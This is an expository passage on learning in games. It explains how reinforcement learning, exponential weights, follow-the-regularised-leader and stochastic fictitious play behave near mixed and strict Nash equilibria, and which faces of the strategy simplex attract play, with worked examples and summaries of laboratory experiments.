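- in a game with more players, a Nash equilibrium that is linearly unstable under the adjusted replicator dynamics.

The adjusted version divides each player's rate of change by that player's average payoff. This adjustment arises because players who earn more accumulate larger totals, so they learn in smaller steps. With two players, it multiplies the eigenvalues for the strategies in use by the same positive number, so it cannot change their signs. For example, if we add 1 to all payoffs in the matching game, both players earn 1.5 on average at the centre, and the eigenvalues change from ±1/2 to ±1/3. With three or more players, different learning speeds may change whether an equilibrium is stable.

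The proof treats Nash equilibria and other resting points separately. Hopkins and Posch illustrate the difference with a two-player game that has three strategies, U, D and B. A player who chooses U or D earns 4 if the other player makes the same choice and 2 otherwise. A player who chooses B earns a fixed amount *a*, whatever the other player does.

If a = 1, B is worse than U and D, and there is a Nash equilibrium in which both players choose U and D with probability 1/2 each and never choose B. Pemantle's theorem does not apply to it, because it lies on the boundary of the strategy space, where the noise in the direction of B vanishes. Hopkins and Posch instead apply Brandière's 1998 theorem, which requires noise only in an unstable direction. All the unstable directions lie inside the face that the players are using, because the eigenvalues that belong to unused strategies are never positive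 at a Nash equilibrium. Here the players drift away from the equilibrium by leaning together towards U or towards D, and there is plenty of noise in this direction because both still choose each of these strategies half the time. Raimond and Tarrès found errors in the closely related theorem of Brandière and Duflo, but these should not matter, because bounded payoffs satisfy the stricter noise conditions of the theorem that replaces it.

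If a = 5, the corner where both players always choose U is not a Nash equilibrium, since B would earn 1 more. The unstable direction now leads out of the face, towards the strategy that the players hardly use, and the noise there vanishes. Hopkins and Posch therefore follow the probability x of the better strategy, rather than rely on the noise, and show that 1/x tends to fall.

The game with payoffs of 2 for U and 1 for D shows how this works. Let q be the propensity of U and Q the total, so that 1/x = Q/q. If the player chooses D, Q rises by 1, and 1/x rises by 1/q. If the player chooses U, both Q and q rise by 2, and 1/x falls. Weighting the two changes by their probabilities gives an average change of

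(1 − x) × (1/q − 2/(q + 2)) = (1 − x) × (2 − q)/(q(q + 2)).

This is negative once q exceeds 2. Propensities never shrink under the Erev–Roth rule, so q stays above 2 and 1/x falls on average in every later round. This makes 1/x a supermartingale, and because it is never negative, it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. So x cannot tend to zero.

q exceeds the threshold because the sum of 1/n is infinite, which guarantees that the player keeps returning to U. For random payoffs in general games, Hopkins and Posch use a threshold equal to the square of the highest possible payoff, divided by the better strategy's advantage near the resting point. The argument fails for Arthur's rule with a small C, because the rescaling shrinks the propensity of U while the player is not choosing U, and the player may never return to it.

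In nearly all partnership games, where both players always receive the same payoff, players who use the Erev–Roth rule therefore converge to a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1. The potential rules out cycles in these games, every mixed equilibrium is a saddle point, and the theorem rules out convergence to saddle points and to corners that are not equilibria. The result also holds for games that become partnership games if we rescale the payoffs. In the game of Chasparis and colleagues with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, players who use the Erev–Roth rule would therefore learn to match, whereas players who use reward-inaction may not.

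Statisticians have studied the one-player version for clinical trials. Hopkins and Posch point out that a rule by Durham, Flournoy and Li (1998) is the same as the Erev–Roth rule. An urn contains balls for each treatment. Doctors draw a ball to choose each new patient's treatment, and add a ball of the same type whenever the treatment succeeds. With probability 1, the share of patients who receive the best treatment tends to 1, but slowly. If two treatments cure 75% and 50% of patients, the share on the worse one shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of patients, so reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many patients. Posch recounts that Arthur compared rules of this kind with human learners and found that people exploit what they have learned much faster, at the risk of getting stuck with an inferior option.

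### Deliberate exploration

Players can also avoid the trap by occasionally trying strategies at random. Suppose a learner with two options tosses a fair coin to choose between them with probability λ, and otherwise chooses A with probability x. Even at x = 0, the learner now tries A with probability λ/2, so x rises by γ × p_A × λ/2 on average. The worse corner is no longer a resting point, and the noise is never zero. The resting point at the better corner moves slightly inwards. For p_A = 0.75, p_B = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, it lies at about x = 0.99, and the learner chooses the worse option in about 1.5% of rounds.

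Chasparis and colleagues limit this drawback by letting players explore only near the corners. A player does not explore until the probability of one strategy exceeds a threshold β close to 1. Above β, the exploration probability rises smoothly, reaching λ at the corner. Interior resting points do not move. Each strict equilibrium shifts to a resting point just inside the simplex that still attracts nearby states, and small neighbourhoods of corners that are not Nash equilibria contain no resting points. With β = 0.995 and λ = 0.001, the mean dynamic of their game leads from a complete mismatch to an equilibrium in which the players match.

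For a class of potential games that includes games with a common payoff, they prove that the process enters a small neighbourhood of these remaining resting points with probability 1 and stays there in the long run. The guarantee requires λ to be small enough and β close enough to 1 for the game in question. Ruling out mixed equilibria requires a separate condition on the noise. This condition holds in the game with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, so the players end up close to one of the two pure equilibria.

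Chasparis, Shamma and Rantzer (2015), in *Nonconvergence to saddle boundary points under perturbed reinforcement learning*, develop the idea further and interpret the random choices as mutations, as in evolutionary biology. A practical weakness of these results is the shrinking step size, which makes learners ever slower to respond. *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size* (2017) keeps the exploration but holds the step size constant. A player with constant steps who never explored could abandon a better strategy for good, as the investors can. Exploration ensures that the player keeps trying every strategy, but it also means that play never settles completely.

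## When can noisy learning converge to a mixed equilibrium?

Players of the matching game who draw their choices independently avoid the mixed equilibrium, and the two pure equilibria attract them. Other games have no pure equilibrium. One is matching pennies, the variant of the matching game in which player 2 earns 1 for a mismatch instead of a match. At every corner, one player gains by switching, and the only equilibrium is the centre, where both choose A with probability 1/2. Whether players learn to play it depends on the rule they use. With exponential weights, they circle round the centre forever, while rules that gradually forget the past can bring them to rest at or near it.

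### Why the replicator dynamics have no attracting mixture

With two strategies each, the replicator flow preserves area once we adjust its speed, which rules out an attracting mixture. In the players' scores, it does so without any adjustment. In the matching game, let U and W again be the two score differences. Under the replicator dynamics,

U' = 2y − 1 and W' = 2x − 1,

where x depends only on U, and y only on W. Over a short time, all states with the same W shift sideways by the same distance, and all states with the same U shift up or down by the same distance. A small square patch of states becomes skewed, but its area stays the same.

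Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) prove in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* that the flow preserves volume in every finite game. This holds because the payoff of a strategy depends on what the other players do and not on the player's own scores. An equilibrium in which all players use all their strategies corresponds to a single point in the space of score differences, so a volume-preserving flow cannot bring all nearby states to it.

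Strict equilibria can attract because they lie infinitely far away in this space. Near the corner (1, 1) of the matching game, U and W both grow at a rate of almost 1. After 10 units of time, states that start with U between 5 and 6 have U between about 15 and 16, so the patch has moved without shrinking. But the interval covered by the corresponding probabilities of A has shrunk from a length of 0.004 to 0.0000002.

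In a two-player game, let a and b be the displacements of the players' strategies from an interior equilibrium. Each player's payoff gaps depend only on the other's strategy, so the linearisation has the form a' = Mb, b' = Na for two matrices M and N. If the displacement (a, b) grows at rate λ, then (a, −b) grows at rate −λ, so the eigenvalues come in pairs, λ and −λ. Either one of them has a positive real part and the equilibrium is a saddle point, as in the matching game, or all of them have real part zero, as in matching pennies. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004) report in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games* that the second case occurs in an open set of games with three strategies per player, so it is not a rare coincidence.

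With three players the eigenvalues need not form pairs, but they still add up to zero. In James Jordan's 1993 game, player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to mismatch player 1. If a player gets 1 for success and 0 for failure, the eigenvalues at the centre are −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i. The centre is the game's only equilibrium, and the positive real parts make it linearly unstable, so paths spiral away from it.

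### Why one population can settle on a mixture

The volume argument fails when a population plays against itself, because a strategy's payoff then depends on its own share. In the one-population hawk–dove game, hawk's score minus dove's changes at rate 1 − 2p, where p is the share of hawks. This rate falls as the score difference rises, so nearby states move closer together.

Biologists call a mixture x* an evolutionarily stable strategy if it earns more against any nearby state x than x earns against itself. To see that it attracts, take the logarithms of the current shares and add them up, weighting each by its share in x*. This sum is largest at x*, and by the replicator equation it changes at the rate

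(payoff of x* against x) − (payoff of x against x),

which is positive near x*. In the hawk–dove game the rate is (1 − 2p)²/2.

In hawk-dove, learning can converge to the mixed equilibrium even when it is noisy. Suppose a learner uses exponential weights with steps of 1/n and always meets a copy that shares its scores. The hawk score minus the dove score rises by 1/n if the copy plays dove and falls by 1/n if it plays hawk. This difference converges to zero with probability 1, so play converges to the mixed equilibrium. When two learners keep separate scores, an interior mixed equilibrium is usually unstable. Hofbauer and Hopkins note that in almost all symmetric two-player games, the linearisation there has an eigenvalue with positive real part.

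### Strictness and follow-the-regularised-leader

Exponential weights belongs to a family of rules with the name follow-the-regularised-leader. A player adds up the payoffs that each strategy earned or would have earned, and then picks the mixed strategy x that maximises

(average score of x) − h(x),

where the average weights each strategy's score by its probability in x, and h is a penalty for concentrating on few strategies. Without the penalty, the player would simply choose the strategy with the highest score, the leader. If h is the sum of xᵢ ln xᵢ, the result is exponential weights. If h is half the sum of the squares xᵢ², a player with two strategies chooses A with probability (1 + U)/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

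The choice of h affects how play approaches a pure equilibrium. With the quadratic penalty, the continuous-time equations of the matching game are U' = W and W' = U until a probability reaches 0 or 1. Starting from U = W = 0.1, the players reach the corner (1, 1) after ln 10, or about 2.3, units of time, whereas under the replicator dynamics they would approach it but never reach it.

These rules are popular because, with suitable step sizes, they guarantee no regret, meaning that in the long run a player earns on average at least as much as the best fixed strategy would have earned against the same opponents. This guarantee does not imply that play settles down. Flokas and colleagues prove that only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under the deterministic, continuous-time version of any such rule. The proof assumes that every unused strategy earns strictly less than the strategies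 in use, which holds at all equilibria of almost all games.

Volume preservation rules out asymptotic stability for equilibria in which all players use all their strategies. Mixed equilibria that leave some strategies out need an extra step, because states near the boundary correspond to a region of infinite volume. Under exponential weights, we can apply the volume argument inside the equilibrium's face, because paths that start there never leave it. Under the quadratic penalty, paths can move between faces. But if such an equilibrium were asymptotically stable, all paths starting nearby would drop the unused strategies within a finite time, which would again contradict volume preservation.

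*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the result to discrete rounds and noisy payoffs. Each player sees an estimate of every strategy's payoff, with random and possibly biased errors. This includes players who learn after each round what each strategy would have earned, and players who see only their own payoff. If a player who sees only their own payoff chose a strategy with probability 0.1 and earned 1, the estimate for that strategy is 1/0.1 = 10, and the estimate for every other strategy is 0. These estimates are right on average but can vary enormously, so the players also explore at random with a small probability that shrinks over time. Suitable step sizes shrink slightly faster than 1/n^(2/3), and suitable exploration probabilities slightly faster than 1/n^(1/3), where n is the round number.

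In both cases, for almost all games and small enough steps, an equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict. Near a strict equilibrium, the disadvantage of every other strategy adds up over the rounds, and with high probability the errors never add up enough to drive the players away.

### What the instability result does not rule out

Giannou and colleagues assume that the errors in players' payoff estimates do not vanish at a mixed equilibrium. In each round, at least one player must have two strategies, both in use at the equilibrium, whose estimated payoffs differ by at least some β > 0 with positive probability. This condition holds in almost all games when players see the results of independent draws, because two strategies could earn the same against everything the opponents might draw only if the game had a coincidental tie.

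The proof then needs only one round. If the step size in that round is γ, a score difference jumps by at least γβ with some probability π > 0. Near a mixed equilibrium the probabilities respond smoothly to the scores, so the jump changes the probabilities by some minimum amount. The process therefore leaves any neighbourhood smaller than this amount with probability at least π, however close to the equilibrium it starts. In the matching game with a step size of 0.1, the first round moves each player's probability of A from 0.5 to either 0.525 or 0.475, so the process immediately leaves any neighbourhood of the centre narrower than 0.025.

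Stochastic asymptotic stability requires the learning process to stay close to an equilibrium as well as converge to it, so a mixed equilibrium can lack this stability even if learning always converges to it. The hawk–dove learner who meets copies of itself, for example, jumps away from the even mixture in the first round but still converges to it with probability 1. The two drivers who hear the same radio report are an example within the model of Giannou and colleagues. The reports keep the estimated payoffs of the two roads apart, so the noise condition holds, but drivers who start with equal scores still reach the mixed equilibrium with probability 1.

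We need the stronger arguments about exciting noise to show that learning has probability zero of converging to a mixed equilibrium. These arguments apply to saddle points but not to equilibria where all eigenvalues have real part zero.

### Matching pennies under two rules

The centre of matching pennies is an equilibrium of this kind, and the replicator dynamics circle round it on closed loops. To see what noise does, let

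E = −½ ln(16x(1 − x)y(1 − y)),

which is zero at the centre and infinite at the edges of the square. Suppose both players use exponential weights with steps of 1/n and learn what each strategy would have earned. The mean motion leaves E unchanged, but because E curves upwards in both scores, the random jumps of ±1/n raise its expected value. They raise it by at most 1/(4n²) per round, and the sum of these terms over all rounds is finite. So E converges with probability 1 to a random level. This level is zero with probability zero, because after any round the noise still to come is large enough to matter near the centre.

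The players therefore approach one of the closed loops and circle it forever. Near the centre, a lap takes 4π (about 12.6) units of time, so each lap takes about 290,000 times as many rounds as the one before. An observer who watched a million rounds would see roughly one lap and might mistake the slow drift for convergence.

The Erev–Roth rule has almost the same mean dynamic but a different outcome, because players who earn more learn in smaller steps. Hofbauer and Hopkins report a 2001 proof by Beggs that learning under this rule converges in zero-sum games. For mixed equilibria, his result covers games with two strategies per player.

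Let the winner of each round of matching pennies earn 2 and the loser 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the players' average earnings per round so far. The speeds of learning are then 1/q₁ and 1/q₂ instead of being equal, and with a = x − 1/2 and b = y − 1/2, the logarithm of x(1 − x)y(1 − y) changes at the rate

4ab × (1/q₂ − 1/q₁).

If ab is positive, matches are more common than mismatches, so player 1 is currently winning. Average earnings follow current earnings with a delay, so over a whole lap the player who is winning tends to be the one with the higher average. The rate is then positive more often than negative, and the state spirals inwards. A precise version uses D = q₁ − q₂, which obeys D' = 4ab − D. Since q₁ + q₂ tends to 3, the quantity

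ln(x(1 − x)y(1 − y)) + 2 ln(9 − D²)

rises at the rate 4D²/(9 − D²) once the sum has settled. It stops rising for good only at the centre.

The pull towards the centre is extremely weak. Near the centre, the squared distance shrinks like 6.5/ln n, where n is the number of rounds, so reaching a distance of 0.1 takes around 10²⁰⁰ times as many rounds as reaching 0.2. Over any realistic number of rounds, players using the Erev–Roth rule in this game also circle the equilibrium.

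### Stochastic fictitious play

Players approach mixtures much faster under stochastic fictitious play, in which they give slightly randomised best replies to the frequencies of past choices. Fudenberg and Kreps introduced this rule in 1993 and explained the randomness by small shocks that each player privately observes in their own payoffs before each round. The player always has a clear best reply to the shocked payoffs, but the choice looks random to an opponent. For one distribution of the shocks, the choice probabilities take the logit form with noise η.

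The state is the list of past frequencies, and in round n a new observation changes it by a fraction 1/n. If p(y) is player 1's vector of choice probabilities against the frequencies y, and q(x) is player 2's against x, the mean dynamic is

x' = p(y) − x, y' = q(x) − y.

The terms −x and −y appear because each new observation dilutes the old ones, and they make it possible for a mixture to attract nearby states. *Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems Arising from Fictitious Play in Perturbed Games* (Benaïm and Hirsch, 1999) shows that the volume of any set of states shrinks like exp(−dt), where d is the dimension of the state space. In a two-player game with two strategies each, the area falls to a quarter whenever the number of rounds doubles.

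The same terms lower every eigenvalue by 1. For logit choice, as Hofbauer and Hopkins show, the eigenvalues at a mixed equilibrium of the perturbed game are μ/η − 1, where μ runs through the eigenvalues of the replicator dynamics' linearisation matrix at the same point. In these examples the mixed equilibrium is at the centre whatever the noise:

| Game | Replicator eigenvalues | Eigenvalues under logit fictitious play | Does the mixture attract? |
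|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | ±1/2 | −1 ± 1/(2η) | only if η is above 1/2 |
| Matching pennies | ±i/2 | −1 ± i/(2η) | yes |
| Jordan's three-player game | −1/2 and 1/4 ± 0.43i | −1 − 1/(2η) and −1 + 1/(4η) ± 0.43i/η | only if η is above 1/4 |
| Hawk–dove, one population | −1/2 | −1 − 1/(2η) | yes |

Matching pennies has changed most, because its eigenvalues now have real part −1. The mean motion therefore removes displacements quickly, and the remaining distance from the centre comes mostly from recent noise and shrinks like 1/√n.

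Benaïm and Hirsch analyse Jordan's game for a wider class of shocks. If the shocks are small, play converges to the only equilibrium with probability zero, and the frequencies approach a repeating cycle. If the shocks are large enough, the frequencies converge. The general theorems on linearly unstable points and attractors apply to stochastic fictitious play if the mean dynamic is smooth and every combination of choices is always possible. Players may therefore settle on an attractor that gives everyone a lower payoff than another attractor would.

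For games with two players and two strategies each, Benaïm and Hirsch also show that if the players' shocks are independent, the frequency of each pair of choices tends to the product of the two individual frequencies. The players therefore end up randomising independently, rather than alternating in a pattern that merely has the right averages.

### Which games let fictitious players reach a mixture

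Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that in every two-player zero-sum game, the mean dynamic of stochastic fictitious play has a single rest point and all paths converge to it. The proof measures how much each player could still gain, in perturbed payoffs, by switching to a best reply. The sum of the two gains falls along every path. The terms in its rate of change that come from the game itself cancel because one player's loss is the other's gain, and the remaining terms are negative except at the rest point.

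The result extends to rescaled zero-sum games, which become zero-sum after we multiply a player's payoffs by a positive number or add amounts that depend only on the opponent's choice. These changes do not affect best replies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, prove convergence for zero-sum games, potential games, and one-population games with an interior evolutionarily stable strategy.

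The limit is an equilibrium of the game with shocks and lies only near the original one. Suppose player 1 earns 3 for a match on A, 1 for a match on B and 0 for a mismatch, while player 2 earns 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. In equilibrium, player 1 chooses A with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 1/4. Under logit fictitious play the players converge to

| Noise η | Player 1's probability of A | Player 2's probability of A |
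|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.338 |
| 0.1 | 0.554 | 0.255 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.250 |
| 0 (exact equilibrium) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With much noise, player 1 leans towards A, the strategy with the larger prize, although an equilibrium player would not.

In partnership games, by contrast, the noise-adjusted average payoff rises along every path, so play converges to equilibria of the perturbed game. But when the noise is small enough, every isolated interior mixed equilibrium is a saddle point, and so are the mixed equilibria on the boundary if choice is logit. Noisy players therefore avoid them and end up near a pure equilibrium. Almost all two-player games with two strategies each are rescaled versions of zero-sum or partnership games, so these results settle the question for them.

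Larger games can belong to neither class. Hofbauer and Hopkins prove that if an isolated interior equilibrium is stable for every admissible form of noise, the game must be a rescaled zero-sum game. In all other games, some form of noise makes the equilibrium unstable, but it may still be stable under the noise that players actually face. Ellison and Fudenberg found in 2000 that many games with three strategies per player have mixed equilibria that are stable for some noise. Hofbauer and Hopkins's proof also defines noise broadly enough to include penalties for playing extreme mixtures that no random shocks to payoffs could reproduce. They conjecture that the theorem still holds for random shocks alone.

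### Forgetting in the replicator dynamics

Exponential weights can be made to forget in the same way. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026), in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics*, study a one-population rule in which the scores z follow

z' = −az + k × payoffs,

and the shares are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With a = 0 and k = 1 this is the replicator equation. With a positive a, old payoffs fade, and the resting points are the logit equilibria with noise η = a/k.

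Abdelraouf and colleagues prove that, for every game with smooth payoffs, some choice of a and k makes such a resting point asymptotically stable. In one example with three strategies, the replicator equation has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at the even mixture. With forgetting, these become k − a and −k − a, so the mixture attracts whenever a exceeds k. They also show that adding a filtered memory of recent payoffs to the accumulated scores cannot achieve this with any stable filter, because a positive real eigenvalue always remains.

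Forgetting makes the learning rule less accurate. An interior Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the new rule only if it gives every strategy the same probability. At any other resting point, a player could gain up to η ln m by switching, where m is the number of strategies. Less noise reduces this bound but can make the resting point unstable again. In the matching game, the noise that makes the centre stable also leaves the players with no stable way to match reliably.

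The theorem concerns the deterministic equation. If payoffs are noisy and the step size shrinks over time, the general result on attractors implies that learning converges to the stable resting point with positive probability, provided it can get close to that point.

### What people do in the laboratory

People who learn by such rules should abandon an unstable mixture for a pure equilibrium or, if there is none, for a cycle. Market-entry games test the first prediction. Suppose six players decide in every round whether to enter a market. Entering pays 2 × (2.1 − m) more than staying out, where m is the number of entrants. In each of the 15 pure equilibria, two players enter and four stay out. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which everybody enters with probability 0.22. This equilibrium is a saddle point of the replicator dynamics. It has one eigenvalue of −1.72, for changes that all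 six players make together, and five eigenvalues of +0.34, for changes that make the players differ from one another.

Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, show that learning theory predicts sorting in these games: some players always enter and others always stay out. Earlier experiments had matched neither the pure nor the mixed equilibria. Duffy and Hopkins suspected that those experiments were too short, so they let their subjects play for longer. In contrast to subjects with full information, those with minimal information began to approach equilibrium only after close to 100 rounds. This slow start fits the theory, since players who begin with similar habits have to develop differences before they can sort.

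To test the second prediction, we need a game without a pure equilibrium and a precise account of what players do if they don't converge to the mixed one. *Learning in games with unstable equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) gives such an account for players who put more weight on recent rounds. Their choices and beliefs may cycle forever, but the average over time often converges to the average over the cycle. The paper calls this average the TASP (time average of the Shapley polygon), after the cycle that Lloyd Shapley discovered in 1964. The TASP may or may not be close to the Nash equilibrium.

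In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, the cycle visits the three strategies equally, so average play is the same whether players cycle or settle at the equilibrium. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) therefore adds a fourth strategy, called Dumb. Its two games have the same unique equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time. The equilibrium is stable under learning in one game and unstable in the other, where the cycle never includes Dumb.

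Two versions of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, Dumb, show how this can happen. In both, rock, paper and scissors earn 0 for a loss and 10 against Dumb, while Dumb earns 80 against each of them and 0 against itself. A tie earns 90 and a win 120 in the first version, and a tie earns 60 and a win 150 in the second. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, each of the three earns an average of 70 in both versions, so both have the same equilibrium, in which Dumb has probability 1/2 and the others have 1/6 each.

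Now suppose that everybody plays the best reply to recent play, which is currently rock. As rock becomes more common, its payoff approaches the payoff for a tie. If a tie gives 90, the payoff of the best reply rises above 80 and stays there. Dumb never earns more than 80, so players stop choosing it for good, and play then rotates among rock, paper and scissors. If a tie gives 60, the payoff of the best reply drifts down towards 60, and Dumb becomes attractive again.

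Cason and colleagues matched subjects at random and ran the games with high and low payoffs. Hofbauer and Hopkins point out that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as dividing the noise by it, so an equilibrium that is unstable at high stakes can be stable at low ones. As the theory predicts, subjects chose Dumb less often and played further from the Nash equilibrium in the unstable game with high payoffs.

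Cason, Friedman and Hopkins found a similar result in a second experiment, *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles* (2020). Subjects set prices in continuous time in a market whose only equilibrium has sellers charging different prices. The distribution of prices was close to the equilibrium distribution under parameters for which learning theory predicts a stable equilibrium, but prices were higher than in equilibrium under parameters for which it predicts an unstable one.

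Average play does not always reveal instability. *A Simple Test of Learning Theory* reports an experiment in which fixed pairs of subjects repeatedly played one of two games with three strategies each. In theory, the mixed equilibrium is stable in one game and, if payoffs are high enough, unstable in the other. Average play was close to the equilibrium in both games at all stakes, although the data contained strong cycles. This is evidence that instability does not always drive average play far from equilibrium. Play could still cycle endlessly, since the average over a cycle can lie close to the equilibrium.

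## Which faces of the simplex attract noisy learning?

If a game has no strict equilibrium, no single state attracts the replicator dynamics or the noisy rules that Giannou and colleagues studied. Players may still give up some strategies for good while their use of the others keeps changing. The state then approaches a face of the strategy space and continues to move within it. A strict equilibrium is the special case in which the face is a single corner.

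### Closure under better replies

A set of pure strategies for each player spans a face. The face is closed under better replies if, at every state on it, each pure strategy outside these sets earns its player strictly less than that player's current average payoff. Ritzberger and Weibull proved in 1995 that a face is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics if and only if it is closed in this sense. They also showed that every such face contains an essential component of Nash equilibria, a connected set of equilibria that has an equilibrium close to it after any small change in the payoffs.

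If an outside strategy's advantage over current play is negative at every corner of the face, it is negative everywhere on the face. This is because its advantage at any state on the face is the average of its advantages at the corners, weighted by the probability that the players' draws produce each corner.

We can therefore find the closed faces from a graph. Its nodes are the combinations of pure strategies, and an arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can make the change without lowering their own payoff. A face is closed if and only if no arrow leads from one of its corners to a combination outside it. We can find the smallest closed face containing a given corner by starting with that corner's strategies, adding every strategy to which an arrow leads, forming all combinations of the strategies collected so far, and repeating until no arrow leads out. The whole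 strategy space is closed because nothing lies outside it, so every game has at least one minimal closed face, meaning one that contains no smaller closed face.

Half of the theorem follows directly from the replicator equation. On a closed face, every outside strategy earns less than the average by at least some fixed amount m, and by continuity the gap is still almost m or more near the face. The strategy's share therefore shrinks exponentially there, at a rate of almost m or more. If the face is not closed, an arrow leads from one of its corners to an outside strategy. A state on this edge either moves away from the face or, if the two payoffs are equal, stays where it is, so it does not return to the face.

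The definition of a closed face has to use pure replies. Boone and Mertikopoulos, and Cauvin and colleagues, state it for mixed replies but test only pure ones in their proofs. If mixed replies counted, hardly any face would be closed, because a player who is losing badly could improve by switching to a mixture that puts a small weight on a terrible strategy outside the face.

### Matching pennies with a third strategy

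Suppose the winner of each round of matching pennies earns 1 and the loser −1. We add a strategy C that always earns −2, and A and B earn 0 against it. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

| Player 1 \ Player 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| B | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, −2 |
| C | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

The face on which both players use only A and B is closed, because each player earns at least −1 at each of its four corners and would earn −2 by switching to C.

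No smaller face is closed. At each corner of the face, one player is losing and would gain 2 by switching between A and B. On each side, one player uses both strategies and the other uses only one. The player with one strategy loses at one end of the side and would gain there by switching to the missing strategy. Only four of the strategy space's 49 faces are closed: the one with A and B for both players, the two that add C for one player, and the whole space.

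Under the replicator dynamics, C therefore disappears while the players keep cycling through mixtures of A and B. These cycles fill the whole face on which only A and B are played, so no smaller set inside it is an attractor. The face contains the game's only Nash equilibrium, the even mixture of A and B, but the players do not settle there.

In this example C does worse than A and B whatever the opponent does, so it disappears from every interior start. But the face with A and B can be closed even when C sometimes does better. Suppose both players earn 1 if both choose C, and all other payoffs stay the same. The face with A and B is still closed, because a player who switches to C alone still earns −2. The corner where both choose C is now a strict equilibrium, because a player who switches away from it earns 0 instead of 1. The game now has two minimal closed faces, and the starting point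 determines which one the replicator dynamics approach.

### Faces that attract without being closed

If C pays −1/2 instead of −2, the game is, up to a rescaling of the payoffs, a case of one in Balkenborg, Hofbauer and Kuzmics (2013), *Refined best reply correspondence and dynamics*. An even mixture of A and B earns 0 against everything, so it is always better than C. But at any corner of the face with A and B, the loser earns −1 and would do better by switching to C, so an arrow leads out of the face. The only closed face is therefore the whole game.

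Under the replicator dynamics, play that starts near a corner can move far from the face. Suppose player 1 chooses A almost with certainty, and player 2 starts with probability 0.01 for C, 10⁻¹² for B, and the rest for A. Player 2 is losing, and relative to A, the share of C grows at rate 0.5 and that of B at rate 2. But B starts so far behind that C reaches a probability of about 85% before B overtakes it. The same happens however close to the face we start, if the initial share of B is small enough, so the face is not stable.

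C still disappears in the long run. Suppose that the players use exponential weights and learn after each round what every strategy would have earned. In every round, A and B would have earned a total of 0, because one wins when the other loses, and both earn 0 against C. The score of C therefore falls behind the average score of A and B by exactly half a step size per round, whichever strategies the players draw. The probability of C is at most half the exponential of minus this gap, so it tends to zero from every interior start. Closure is the condition for play both to stay near a face and to converge to it, but a face that is not closed can still attract every interior start.

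This example also contradicts Boone and Mertikopoulos's claim that minimal closed faces contain no dominated strategies. Here the minimal closed face is the whole game, which includes the dominated strategy C. Balkenborg and colleagues regard it as a weakness of the approach that even the smallest closed face is very large in many games. They prefer dynamics in which well-informed players switch only to best replies. Such players would never choose C, because at least one of A and B always earns 0 or more.

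### Why noise does not pull play away from a closed face

With random payoffs, an excluded strategy sometimes looks good by chance. To see why this rarely matters, we can follow the logarithm of its probability. Under exponential weights, by Jensen's inequality,

change in ln(probability of C) ≤ step size × (observed payoff of C − average observed payoff),

where the average weights the observed payoffs of all the player's strategies by their current probabilities. Near a closed face, the bracket is at most −m on average. Its sum over many rounds consists of a downward trend, which is proportional to the time elapsed, and of noise, which partly cancels.

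Cauvin and colleagues make this comparison in continuous time, with random shocks that hit all scores continuously and may be correlated. If the shocks have a variance of at most σ² per unit of time, the noise in ln(probability of C) has a variance of at most 2σ²t after t units. For m = 1 and σ = 1, the trend lowers the logarithm by at least 100 within 100 units, while the noise typically changes it by about 14 or less. By the law of the iterated logarithm, even the largest excursions of this noise grow only like √(t ln ln t).

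Noise is most likely to push learning off the face at the beginning, before the trend has built up a margin. The probability that noise ever raises the logarithm to M above its starting value is at most exp(−mM/σ²). We bound the probability of leaving the face by summing this expression over all excluded strategies.

In the game where both players earn 1 if both choose C, C earns at least 0.98 less than current play as long as neither player's probability of C exceeds e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If both players start at e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%, the logarithm of a player's probability has to rise by 5 to reach that level. When the shocks to the scores are independent with σ = 1, the chance that this ever happens for either player is at most 2 × exp(−0.98 × 5), or about 1.5%. If σ is 2, the same bound requires a start at e⁻²⁵. Stronger noise therefore does not change which faces attract, but play has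 to start closer to them for the same guarantee.

Under follow-the-regularised-leader rules with a bounded, steep penalty h, a face is stochastically asymptotically stable if and only if it is closed under better replies, whatever the strength of the noise. This is the main part of Theorem 2 of Cauvin and colleagues. A penalty is steep if its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. Exponential weights has a bounded, steep penalty, so the theorem applies to it.

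Conversely, suppose that C does at least as well as current play at some corner of the face, and that the players start on the edge from this corner to C. The score of C then has no downward trend relative to that of the strategy in use, and the noise makes the difference between the scores fluctuate without bound. At times the probability of C is therefore close to 1, so the process does not stay near the face.

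### Discrete rounds and realised payoffs

Boone and Mertikopoulos had stated the same equivalence for learning in rounds. In their Theorem 2, players with steep penalties update their scores with estimates of the payoffs, and the theorem allows

- step sizes that are constant or shrink like 1/nᵃ, with a at most 1;
- systematic errors in the estimates, as long as these shrink like some power of 1/n;
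- random errors that may even grow, as long as they grow more slowly than √n.

The √n limit on the size of the errors again comes from comparing noise with the trend. With constant steps and errors of size nˢ, the accumulated noise is about n^(s+1/2) after n rounds. The trend is proportional to n, so it outgrows the noise if s is below 1/2.

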